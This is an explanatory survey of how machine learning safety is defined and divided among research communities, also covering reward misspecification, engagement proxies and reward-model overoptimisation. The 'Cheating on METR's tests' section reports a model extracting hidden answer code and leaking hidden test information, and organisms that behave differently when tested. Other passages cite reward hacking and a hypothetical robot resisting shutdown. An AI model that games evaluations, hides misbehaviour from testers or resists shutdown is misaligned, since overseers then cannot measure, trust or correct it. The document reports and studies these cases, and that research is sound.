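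A program that infers people's aims from their behaviour can infer the wrong ones. For example, it might watch a nurse adjust the infusion pump whenever an alarm signals low blood pressure. The nurse may want healthy blood pressure or may want the alarm to stop, and the recordings fit both. A program that inferred the second aim would behave correctly until it had the chance to disconnect the alarm. Experts also make mistakes, which a program can confuse with preferences. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a program can't use behaviour to distinguish the two without assumptions about how people fall short of their aims.

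The method nevertheless worked in some tasks that are hard to describe with a formula. Pieter Abbeel and colleagues used expert pilots' demonstrations to teach a helicopter aerobatics. A related idea treats the designer's stated reward as evidence about the true one. Leike and colleagues describe a version by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others in which the agent acts cautiously when the stated reward is ambiguous. This version showed promise in avoiding side effects, though only on toy problems.

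### Engagement as a proxy

A recommender system chooses a few videos, posts or products from millions. Its designers want users to find something worthwhile, but they can record only engagement, such as clicks, viewing time, comments and shares. Suppose 10% of the people shown a video with a sensational title click on it, and they watch for 30 seconds. Only 4% click on another video, but they watch for five minutes. A system that maximises clicks recommends the first video. A system that maximises viewing time recommends the second, because it averages 0.04 × 300 = 12 seconds per person shown the video, compared with 0.10 × 30 = 3 seconds for the first.

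YouTube switched from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by viewing time in 2012. Its engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin explained in 2016 that ranking by clicks tends to promote deceptive videos that people don't finish. Viewing time is a better proxy, but it is still imperfect because people can spend hours on something they later regret. YouTube later added other signals, including likes and users' answers to surveys.

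In a 2023 experiment on Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested whether ranking posts by engagement gave people what they said they wanted. They showed users posts that the engagement-based algorithm had chosen for them and posts from the same period in reverse chronological order. The algorithm chose more political posts that expressed anger or hostility to the other side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. This is evidence that engagement, the proxy, differed from users' stated preferences on one platform at one time. It doesn't show which better represents users' interests, because people may misreport what they enjoy.

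Recommendations influence what users click on later, so a recommender system changes the data it learns from. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues argue that the usual machine learning documentation describes a fixed model and omits this feedback. They propose a new kind of document that covers what a system is optimising and how it behaves after release.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

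For language models, researchers combined learning from people with training on a reward. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Clark and Amodei had recommended human feedback as a remedy after the boat race, but they also warned that a neural network that supplies the reward may have adversarial examples of its own and give high rewards to things that make no sense.

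In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues found that as they trained a language model against a reward model, human judges rated its summaries better at first and then worse. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against one of these, and checked the results with the large one.

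Their simplest form of optimisation was to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the small reward model scored highest. They measured the strength of optimisation by a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which describes how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. The score from the large reward model closely followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

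where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, choosing the best of about 6 answers (*d* = 1) would give a true score of 0.75. Choosing the best of about 150 (*d* = 2) would give 1, and the best of about 22,000 (*d* = 3) would give 0.75 again. Meanwhile the score from the small reward model keeps rising, so somebody who looked only at that score would not know when to stop. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with β log *d* in place of β*d*. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher peaks.

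The language models were small by later standards, and the large reward model only approximated human judgement, so the fitted numbers are mostly of historical interest. The shape of the curve has held up better, as Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2024 with methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Cheating on METR's tests

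By 2026 specification gaming had made it hard even to measure what a leading model could do. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of more than 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR summarises the results as a 50% time horizon, the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. This does not measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

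METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard software for running agents. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

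The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because doing so removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

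The CoastRunners agent that drove its boat in circles was never told to finish the race, whereas some of METR's tasks explicitly ruled out the strategies that GPT-5.6 Sol used to cheat. The automatic scoring did not fully enforce those instructions. METR does not establish whether the model learned to cheat from faulty rewards in training, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

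METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Even very simple programs have done something similar. In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, the researcher Ofria tested digital organisms in a separate environment and removed any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stopped copying themselves whenever they received those inputs.

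## Why did these communities have so little contact?

Researchers in these communities kept rediscovering each other's results, from fairness criteria to attacks on image classifiers. They had little contact partly because they worked on different problems. A designer of spam filters, for example, had little use for the dynamics of aircraft. But they also missed earlier work on their own problems.

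### Extinction, inequity and accident

Andrus and colleagues compared three fields that overlapped in substance but hardly engaged with one another. AI safety, as they use the term, is research on whether future, more capable systems will do what people want. Fair machine learning deals with models that put some people at a disadvantage. Human-in-the-loop autonomy is their own name for research on robots, vehicles and other automated physical systems that operate around people. They argue that each field formed around a different danger.

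Most of the same researchers also wrote a companion paper, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), which compares how the fields settle disagreements and deal with failure. The table combines the two comparisons.

| | AI safety | Fair machine learning | Human-in-the-loop autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared outcome | Extinction | Inequity | Accident |
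| Time scale | Long term | Present and near future | Mostly the next moments, with some long-term questions |
| Level of abstraction | Very general: any capable agent | Social: institutions and existing inequalities | Physical: machines and the people near them |
| How researchers reach agreement | Expert forecasts | Debate among several disciplines | Certification |
| How they deal with failure | Prevent it by design | Let people contest decisions | Keep the system stable and add redundancy |

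Dean and colleagues use consumer drones as an example. An autonomy researcher would calculate which manoeuvres could end in a collision with a person and look to the aviation regulator for the required level of safety. An AI safety researcher would ask whether a swarm of more capable drones might misinterpret people's goals, and would want an answer before anyone released it. A fairness researcher would ask whom the drone's camera misidentifies and who ends up under surveillance, and might conclude that nobody should use the drone for that purpose. All three would agree that the drone should be safe, fair and able to fly without constant supervision, but according to Dean and colleagues, their fields differ in what they take those words to require.

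Both papers rest on their authors' reading of the fields, and they share most of their authors, so the second doesn't independently support the first. Andrus and colleagues call their description of the autonomy field the more speculative part. Their description of AI safety also poorly fits much of the research on specification, such as the work on training a program to ride a bicycle, which wasn't motivated by worry about extinction.

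The largest omission is security research. Dean and colleagues say their three fields are not a complete list and suggest studying cybersecurity and machine learning in health care later. But security researchers had been studying attacks on learning systems since 2004 and would need their own column in the table. They worry about an opponent defeating the system, their time scale depends on how quickly that opponent adapts, and they test a defence by trying to break it.

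Security and safety researchers also look at harm from opposite directions. A security engineer would ask who might tamper with the hospital's infusion pump, while a safety engineer would ask what the pump might do to the patient. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the AI community has overlooked this difference, and that methods for analysing threats to a system are poorly suited to measuring the harm the system does. It recommends treating an attack as one kind of hazard within a wider safety assessment. But safety work sometimes leaves attacks out. For example, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) discusses robustness but puts cyber-attacks and attacks on training outside its scope.

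### Laws and regulators

In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration works with companies such as Boeing on safety rules, and Dean and colleagues observe that the resulting specifications usually need no further debate. Fairness researchers start from anti-discrimination laws and theories of social justice, and they debate these laws and theories with lawyers and social scientists. An engineer who needs a certificate therefore has to convince different people than a researcher who wants to challenge a lender's decisions.

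This plausibly kept the communities apart, but neither comparison shows that anyone ignored outside research because of it. The law also brought some people together. The computer scientists who turned the four-fifths rule into a formal test for datasets had to learn some employment law first.

### Standards of evidence

Control engineers want proofs, machine learning researchers usually compare benchmark scores, and fairness researchers often audit systems that are already in use. People concerned with advanced AI may have no system to test, so they use thought experiments. In one by Stuart Russell, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The robot doesn't exist, so nobody can audit it, and a control engineer can't prove anything about it without a model of how it works.

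Francis Rhys Ward used the coffee robot in *A tale of two research communities* (2020), a blog post published by the University of York. He had worked in a programme there on the assurance of autonomous systems before moving to research on how AI can learn human values. He described two communities working on "AI safety". Safety engineers worked on current and near-term systems, while a community he called longtermist studied the consequences of AI more capable than people. The longtermist community's classic work dealt with theoretical problems about the goals of such systems. Ward thought safety engineering could help with increasingly powerful AI, and that safety engineers might benefit from understanding the problems such AI would raise. He saw DeepMind's division of the subject into specification, robustness and assurance as a step in that direction. He mentioned fairness only to say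 that he had not covered it.

Ward's post is one person's account, though he knew both sides. In 2025, the National Academies also found "minimal interaction", but between safety engineers and machine learning researchers in general, most of whom do not work on advanced AI.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence about one type of method, research with human subjects. It surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers valued such studies less than researchers on the social side of AI did, and they collaborated across disciplines less than those on the social side or in governance. One technical student thought that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Other objections were more about quality. A policy manager, for example, called existing trials of how people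 work with AI poorly designed.

Bo and colleagues also asked participants to rate how much each of 12 barriers had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time scored highest at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Doubts about whether the methods fitted their research averaged 1.3, and effects on their careers averaged 0.93. One interviewee estimated the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, while another had to give up a study that would have cost $300,000. Practical obstacles seem to matter more than disapproval for this type of research.

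Bo and colleagues recruited their survey participants mainly from a conference that mixes disciplines, and 77 of the 93 identified with more than one research area. The survey therefore probably understates the divisions. It also can't show how control engineers regard benchmarks or how security researchers regard proofs.

### Venues and training

Human-robot interaction researchers have had their own symposium since the 1990s, and fairness researchers have had two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. When Andrus and colleagues wrote in 2021, AI safety researchers had no independent conference. They met at workshops within larger conferences and at talks in laboratories such as OpenAI, and they often published their newest work as preprints and blog posts.

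In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) checked whether papers in AI ethics and AI safety referred to the other field. They used 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model classified the papers. About 75% of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and about 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics. The separation is well documented, but these figures can't show whether separate venues caused it or whether people with different interests founded separate venues.

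In an interview, a doctoral student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser wanted only better benchmark scores and more general AI. The student planned to work social questions into the thesis while making it look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee, a theoretical researcher, avoided studies with human subjects because she expected colleagues to attribute her choice of topic to her being a woman. The average rating for career effects was low, which suggests that most participants felt less pressure than these two. Andrus and colleagues proposed changing graduate training to include supervised work with the people a system affects, modelled on the clinics where medical and law students learn to practise.

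### Shared words

Confusion over words appears in the acknowledgements of *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, where Kush Varshney thanked one colleague for asking what he meant by "safety" and two others for asking what he meant by "robustness".

Engineers apply "safety" to a whole system, but Mohseni and colleagues observe that machine learning papers often use the word loosely to mean an algorithm's ability to withstand adversaries, which engineers would call security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reports that technical and policy communities still used "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably or inconsistently, and links this to the fact that the two research communities developed separately.

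Attempts to standardize the vocabulary have had limited success. A 2020 German standard separates robustness against adversaries from robustness against natural corruption, such as noise in an image. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) relates the first to security and the second to safety, but finds that researchers often treat robustness and security as equivalent.

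"Fairness" divides people more deeply, because they disagree about what kind of thing it is. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) contrasts software engineers, who formally define fairness as a property they can verify in a system, with humanities scholars, who look at the hierarchies a system may reproduce. Even if an engineer reports that a university admissions program passes its fairness test, a scholar may ask whether the university should use such a program at all.

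"Value alignment" has a similar problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the subject comes up often both in papers that connect safety and ethics and in papers from one field that attack the other. Some researchers use a safety method, such as a learned reward, to build ethical values into a system. Others object that people's values conflict too much to combine into a single target.

### The abstraction traps

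Even researchers who know each other's work may find that a method from one application fails in another. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) attributes such failures to five "abstraction traps". Abstraction here means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out its surroundings. It lets programmers reuse code, because predicting whether someone will repay a loan, commit a crime or do well in a job becomes the same yes-or-no classification task.

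The portability trap is reusing a method in a social setting it wasn't designed for. When an employer screens résumés, wrongly advancing a candidate creates a little extra work, but wrongly rejecting one ends that person's chances. In criminal justice, a wrong high-risk label can keep someone in jail. A method that equalises one kind of error between groups may therefore suit only one of these settings. Language researchers' domain adaptation methods don't solve this, because they adjust for changes in the distribution of inputs and labels, and you can't tell from that distribution which errors matter most.

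The same trap exists within a single application. Selbst and colleagues note that even two court districts may have different concerns about fairness. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), on search and recommendation, adds that sexism and anti-Black racism are both mathematically "group fairness" problems, although different laws and social processes have sustained them.

The framing trap is to model only part of the system that produces the outcome. Suppose a risk tool recommends detention before trial for 30% of the defendants in each of two groups. A judge follows all these recommendations, but also detains 10% of the remaining defendants in group A and 30% of the remaining defendants in group B. The judge detains 37% of group A and 51% of group B in total, so equal recommendation rates don't guarantee equal detention rates.

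The formalism trap is to assume that a formula captures the full meaning of a social concept. US law forbids an employer to fire someone because of race but often allows the employer to fire the same person for another reason. The outcome is identical, so a criterion that looks only at outcomes can't distinguish the two cases.

The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behaviour in response to a new tool. Judges who see risk scores when sentencing may give more weight to locking up dangerous people, which is only one of several purposes of punishment. The solutionism trap is to ignore the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology.

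Andrus and colleagues found the same traps outside fairness research. People may judge a machine's reliability by how predictable it is, regardless of what an engineer has proved about its safety. Most technical research on automated vehicles treats their effects on traffic as a modeling problem and leaves out the question of whether they should become the main form of transport. Aviation engineers have had to take a wider view because they can't design for flight without understanding cockpit procedures and air traffic control.

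Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and the sociology of technology, and did not measure how often methods fail in a new setting. Researchers also cannot avoid abstraction, because people with different jobs need simplified descriptions to work together, as De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. In a public employment service, a data scientist and a caseworker each see only part of the system, and a simplified explanation of the model can help both make decisions. Abstraction does harm when it leaves out something that matters. Some methods lose little when they move between applications. Shimodaira's weighting, for example, also worked for runway detectors, because the calculation does not depend on what a failure means to the people on board.

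## Who proposed treating machine learning safety as one field, and how did they define it?

The first proposals appeared in 2016, when Kush Varshney at IBM offered a general definition of safety and a group from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley offered a list of problems to work on. Researchers at DeepMind, NVIDIA and several universities later divided the field in their own ways, and by 2025 governments were helping to set its priorities. The proposals differ most over whether fairness belongs to the field.

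### Risk, uncertainty and harm

Engineers have separate safety rules for food, toys, vehicles and chemical plants. Varshney wanted a definition that did not depend on the application. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, he drew on the literature on risk to define safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) applied this definition to a wider range of systems, from surgical robots to loan decisions.

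An unwanted event counts as a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold. A wrong diagnosis may be a harm, but a badly compressed video is only an annoyance. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities, which more knowledge could in principle reduce. If a drug causes a severe reaction in one adult in 1,000, a doctor who prescribes it to adults faces a risk. Prescribing it to a child involves uncertainty if nobody has tested it on children.

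Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that empirical risk minimisation reduces risk but argue that a low average loss is not always enough for safety. The training data may come from a different distribution than the cases the model is used on, and Shimodaira's weighting doesn't help if nobody can find out how the two differ. The training data may also contain no examples of some rare cases, and the model's answers there depend entirely on its inductive bias. They mention a fatal crash in which a car driving itself did not brake for a tall white truck under a bright sky. It was the first known death in more than 130 million miles with that system.

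Average error is also a less reliable guide to results when a model makes few predictions. If a model is wrong 1% of the time in the long run, a website that uses it a million times will see an error rate very close to 1%. A clinic that uses it on ten patients has about a 10% chance of at least one error, which would make its error rate at least 10%.

The loss may leave out what matters to people. For example, Varshney worked on a model to approve loans for solar panels in rural India. Applicants want a loan whether or not they can repay it, the lender wants to approve only people who will probably repay, and society wants the system to treat religious groups and castes fairly. The usual loss reflects only the lender's view. Surnames in that region strongly indicate religion and caste, and using them raised the model's accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made it less fair.

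Varshney's first paper sorted applications into two types. Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, support decisions that can change a person's life. Type B applications, such as choosing the top story on a news site, have minor consequences and run on a huge scale. He observed that Type A applications tend to have more uncertainty, because they have less data and make fewer predictions. A news site can test its model on millions of clicks, so he considered risk minimisation sufficient for it.

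For applications where it isn't sufficient, Varshney and Alemzadeh adapted four strategies from engineering:

- Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, like building an airship without hydrogen. For a model, this means using rules that people can read and leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome. When IBM predicted which employees would resign, readable rules revealed that the model relied on contracts that obliged the staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed time. That pattern would not last.
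- Safety reserves allow for more stress than engineers expect, like a beam that can carry more than its planned load. A model's designers can limit how badly it does under the worst plausible conditions.
- Safe fail means that a system remains safe when it fails, like a circuit with a fuse. A model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. In the IBM data, one employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion and resembled nobody else, so the model's prediction about that person deserved little trust.
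- Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, training and warnings. Publishing a model's source code helps auditors, but they also need the data, because the data shape the model's behaviour as well.

They treated fairness as a safety reserve. The expected harm to a protected group, *R*_protected, should not be much greater than the expected harm to everyone else:

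$$\frac{R_{\text{protected}}}{R_{\text{other}}} \le \frac{5}{4}$$

Varshney adapted the four-fifths rule to limit a model's errors against a protected group. For example, if a model wrongly refuses loans to 12% of creditworthy applicants outside the group, it may wrongly refuse at most 15% of those inside it. His first paper set a minimum of 4/5 on the ratio of the protected group's error rate to the other group's, which would have protected the wrong group. The later paper replaced this with a maximum of 5/4.

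This definition covers lending, medicine and robots, but it excludes some applications where safety problems first appeared. Varshney and Alemzadeh classed spam filters, advertising and media recommendation as data products. They did not count the harms of these systems as safety issues because they considered them delayed and hypothetical. For instance, a person who sees an advertisement for a badly paid job might end up with a worse life years later. They also thought that large-scale testing left little uncertainty. That is doubtful for spam filters, because spammers adapt, and for recommender systems, because clicks are a poor proxy however precisely a company measures them.

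### Five kinds of accident

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) focused on accidents, which they defined as cases where a designer had a certain objective in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They wanted to move away from speculation about superintelligent machines, which critics had called imprecise, and to give researchers problems ready for experiments. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

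- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people don't have time to check every item.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
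- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean factory floors and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

The list is organised by where something goes wrong. In the first two problems, the designer writes down the wrong objective. In scalable oversight, the designer can recognise good behaviour, but checking it often is impractical. In the last two, the objective is right, but the system learns from poor or insufficient data or does damage while learning.

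Amodei and colleagues also argued for studying these problems across applications. A designer could penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but couldn't list everything it might break. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a program might learn about side effects in one job and use that knowledge in another. The researchers acknowledged that case-by-case rules could handle many current problems, but thought increasingly autonomous systems would need "a unified approach". This was a prediction in 2016, and the experiments they proposed had not yet tested it.

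For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues drew on several older fields. They objected that nobody can check the assumption behind Shimodaira's method without labels from the new setting, so the model may fail without warning. Economists had developed methods that assume less. Amodei and colleagues also suggested that a system in an unfamiliar situation could fall back on a cautious policy, and that control engineers' reachability analysis was one way to find one. As far as they knew, nobody had combined these policies with methods for detecting that a model was failing on unfamiliar inputs.

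"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed fairness, privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics, separate from its five problems. It expressed strong support for work on these topics and predicted useful overlap. This division split robustness in two. Changes in the data that happen by chance were one of the five problems, while changes made by an adversary belonged to security.

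### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind divided technical safety research into specification, robustness and assurance, adding assurance to the two-part division in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A 2019 workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, was based on their scheme. The workshop's description, *Safe Machine Learning*, defines specification as stating the purpose of a system, robustness as designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling it before and during use.

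The organisers listed more problems than Amodei and colleagues had, and sorted them under these headings. They put fairness under specification, with reward hacking and side effects. They named lending, hiring, health care and criminal risk assessment, and asked how to keep prejudice and sampling errors in the data from affecting the system. Telling a program to reproduce past loan decisions in effect specifies that it should reproduce any prejudice in them. The organisers put privacy and interpretability (methods for understanding how a model works) under assurance. Robustness included adapting to changed data, exploring safely, verifying a model's properties and avoiding extremely poor performance even in the worst case.

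This classification works well for prejudice in the data, but less well for fairness problems with other causes. The unequal error rates of the commercial face classifiers, for instance, would fit better under robustness.

One of the organisers, Victoria Krakovna, wanted to bring together researchers on current systems and researchers on more advanced future systems. About 100 people attended. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counted the 35 accepted papers by subject:

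| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

The organisers had listed fairness as a topic when inviting submissions, yet only about 6% of the papers were on it. Krakovna said the share on adversarial examples was large because half of the submissions on current systems were on that subject. The 6% figure is a poor measure of how much fairness research existed in 2019, because fairness researchers already had their own conferences, FAccT and AIES, but it does show that listing the topic was not enough to bring many of them to this workshop.

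Participants in the panels agreed that interpretability would help with all of the problems. They also compared reward hacking to adversarial examples, as Clark and Amodei had done after the boat race. One caution was that similar problems may need different solutions, since a method that works on a present-day classifier might be too narrow to make a more capable system follow people's values. The panel on priorities wanted social scientists to have more say in formal definitions of fairness.

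### Two surveys from 2021

Mohseni and colleagues reviewed about 300 papers to connect machine learning methods with engineering practice. They sorted the methods into three strategies that resemble Varshney's. The first is inherently safe design, which covers interpretable models, written specifications and mathematical verification. The second improves a model's performance and robustness to changed data, for example by training on adversarial examples. The third detects errors while the model runs. For example, a vision system might measure its uncertainty, detect that an object is unlike anything in its training data, and return control to the driver before the mistake causes an accident.

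The survey's table of methods has no row for fairness, although its introduction names fairness as a requirement in sensitive applications. The omission suits the survey's purpose. Its authors, who worked at NVIDIA and the University of Texas, wanted a checklist of ways to reduce prediction errors in self-driving cars, their main example. An engineer could complete the checklist without learning whether the remaining errors fell mainly on one group of pedestrians.

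Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, offered a broader list. They defined the field as research aimed at making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but severe events. Their four problems were:

- Robustness: withstanding adversaries and unusual events.
- Monitoring: detecting malicious use, unreliable predictions and abilities that a model's developers didn't know about.
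- Alignment: building models that represent human values and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety: using machine learning to reduce dangers around a system, for example by finding security flaws in other software or helping officials make better forecasts.

Robustness on this list includes resistance to adversaries, which Amodei and colleagues had assigned to the field of security. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that work on adversaries and work on unusual events might merge, since a system that can withstand a deliberately hostile environment may also cope better with unusual events that arise by chance. They also argued that a learned reward must be robust against the program trained on it, and that an alarm for unusual behaviour can help catch reward hacking. In their view, the four problems depend on one another, and several imperfect defences together can stop accidents that would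 get past any one of them alone.

Like Amodei and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues left fairness off their main list. They named it with privacy, ethics and policy as areas they "strongly support", almost the same wording as in the earlier paper. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both papers, so this agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than agreement between separate groups would be. The 2021 paper did, however, include fairness among the values that models should learn under alignment. Teaching a recommender system what people consider fair might therefore count as safety research, while comparing a lender's error rates by race would belong to a neighbouring field.

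### Priorities for general-purpose AI

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss research priorities. Dawn Song, Lan Xue and six others had drafted the document that became *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), and the participants commented on it. It divides the field by stages in the life of a system:

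- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe the possible harms are.
- Development covers specifying what the system should do, building it and checking the result.
- Control covers monitoring the finished system and intervening when necessary.

The document takes its steps for development from safety engineering, and it uses "control" in roughly the engineering sense.

The document deals mainly with general-purpose models and excludes policy research, so its scope is narrower than that of the earlier proposals. A model that only scores loan applications, for example, falls outside its main focus. The writers had met to agree on priorities, but in 2025 they still found that researchers used many definitions that did not match, so they included a glossary without claiming that it was better than others. A new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*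 (2026), followed in August 2026, with contributors from India's IT ministry, the EU AI Office and the national AI institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea.

The 2025 document built on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and 33 governments backed. That report classifies risks instead of research topics. Its second edition, from February 2026, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. The first edition discussed bias, unreliability and loss of human control as malfunctions.

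### One lending failure under each scheme

Suppose a bank trains a model to approve loans, using data from years of economic growth. At first the model refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, A and B. A recession then hits an industry that employs many people in group B. Many of them find new jobs and could repay a loan, but the model has learned to count a recent job change against applicants. It now refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 30% in group B.

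None of the proposals discusses this exact case. The table shows where it would go under their definitions.

| Proposal | The change in the data | The greater harm to group B |
|---|---|---|
| Varshney and Alemzadeh | Epistemic uncertainty | A safety reserve that is too small |
| Amodei and colleagues | Distributional shift, one of the five problems | Fairness, a related problem outside the five |
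| Ortega's scheme, as used by ICLR | Robustness, under adaptation | Specification, under fairness |
| Mohseni and colleagues | Robustness and error detection | No heading |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Robustness to unusual events | A related area, or alignment if the aim is to teach the model what is fair |
| *The Singapore Consensus* | Mostly outside the scope, unless the bank uses a general-purpose model | Mostly outside the scope, for the same reason |
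| *International AI Safety Report* | A malfunction, if the model is general-purpose | Bias, a malfunction in the first edition, if the model is general-purpose |

The middle column is fairly uniform, since every proposal that covers the model includes failures caused by changed data, and most put them under robustness. The right-hand column varies from a numerical limit inside the definition of safety to no heading at all. Lists also differed in how they treated adversaries, but from 2019 every scheme for machine learning in general included them, while fairness was not included as consistently.

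The choice affects what the bank would notice. If group B makes up a tenth of creditworthy applicants, the overall rate of wrong refusals rises from 10% to 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 30% = 13.8%. An engineer who follows a checklist without fairness might set an alarm at 15% for the whole population, which would not go off. An engineer who applies the 5/4 limit would divide 30% by 12%, get 2.5, and see the problem at once.

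A broader definition of the field can include fairness without settling which kind of fairness the bank should aim for. The 5/4 limit, for example, requires somebody to decide whether a wrong refusal harms an applicant more than a loan the applicant can't repay. Test researchers had found in the 1970s that people could not make such choices using mathematics alone.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

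Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had tested the commercial face classifiers, and Roel Dobbe examined real incidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They found that the existing vocabulary described many of the failures, but a full explanation also had to cover the people and organisations around the technology. Dobbe developed the argument in 2022 with lessons from system safety, Leveson's branch of engineering. If safety depends on how machines and people interact, nobody can establish it by examining a model alone.

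The bank's model could be built according to the advice about failing safely and still be part of an unsafe system. Suppose it passes unusual applications to five loan officers, who can each review 20 a day. It normally passes on 50 a day, but after the recession it passes on 500, and the officers start to accept its provisional scores without opening the files. The applicants then get no proper review, even though the model correctly flagged their applications as uncertain.

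One of the proposals contains evidence for this criticism. Homa Alemzadeh, Leveson and others had analysed 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about surgical robots. Operations were interrupted and patients suffered minor injuries even though the robots had mechanisms for failing safely. According to Varshney and Alemzadeh, these incidents often resulted from a combination of faulty instruments, the surgeon's actions and the patient's medical history.

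Amodei and colleagues define an accident by comparing a system's behaviour with what its designer wanted, which makes their definition especially open to the criticism. If a lender wants only accurate predictions, a model that uses surnames to achieve them is working as intended, so the definition doesn't count this as an accident, even though members of a lower caste may lose out. Varshney and Alemzadeh can describe the same case as a harm because their definition starts from the bad effects on people, including those who never chose the objective.

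Several of the proposals accept part of the criticism. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe models as components of larger systems that include people, and their procedural safeguards cover audits and training. Mohseni and colleagues reserve "safety" for the whole system and say their survey covers only the dependability of one component. CSET uses the same three headings as the ICLR workshop. It leaves out how to fit a system into existing networks and how to train its operators, but considers both important. Hendrycks and colleagues have a heading for systemic safety, though it covers new uses of machine learning more than how to manage the organisation that runs a model.

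One reasonable defense of these lists is that safety engineers also need methods for components. A truck's safety case includes test results for its brakes, and a bank needs to know how its model performs on new data before it can plan its loan officers' work. The research therefore contributes to safety, but a good result for the model does not show that the bank's lending is safe.

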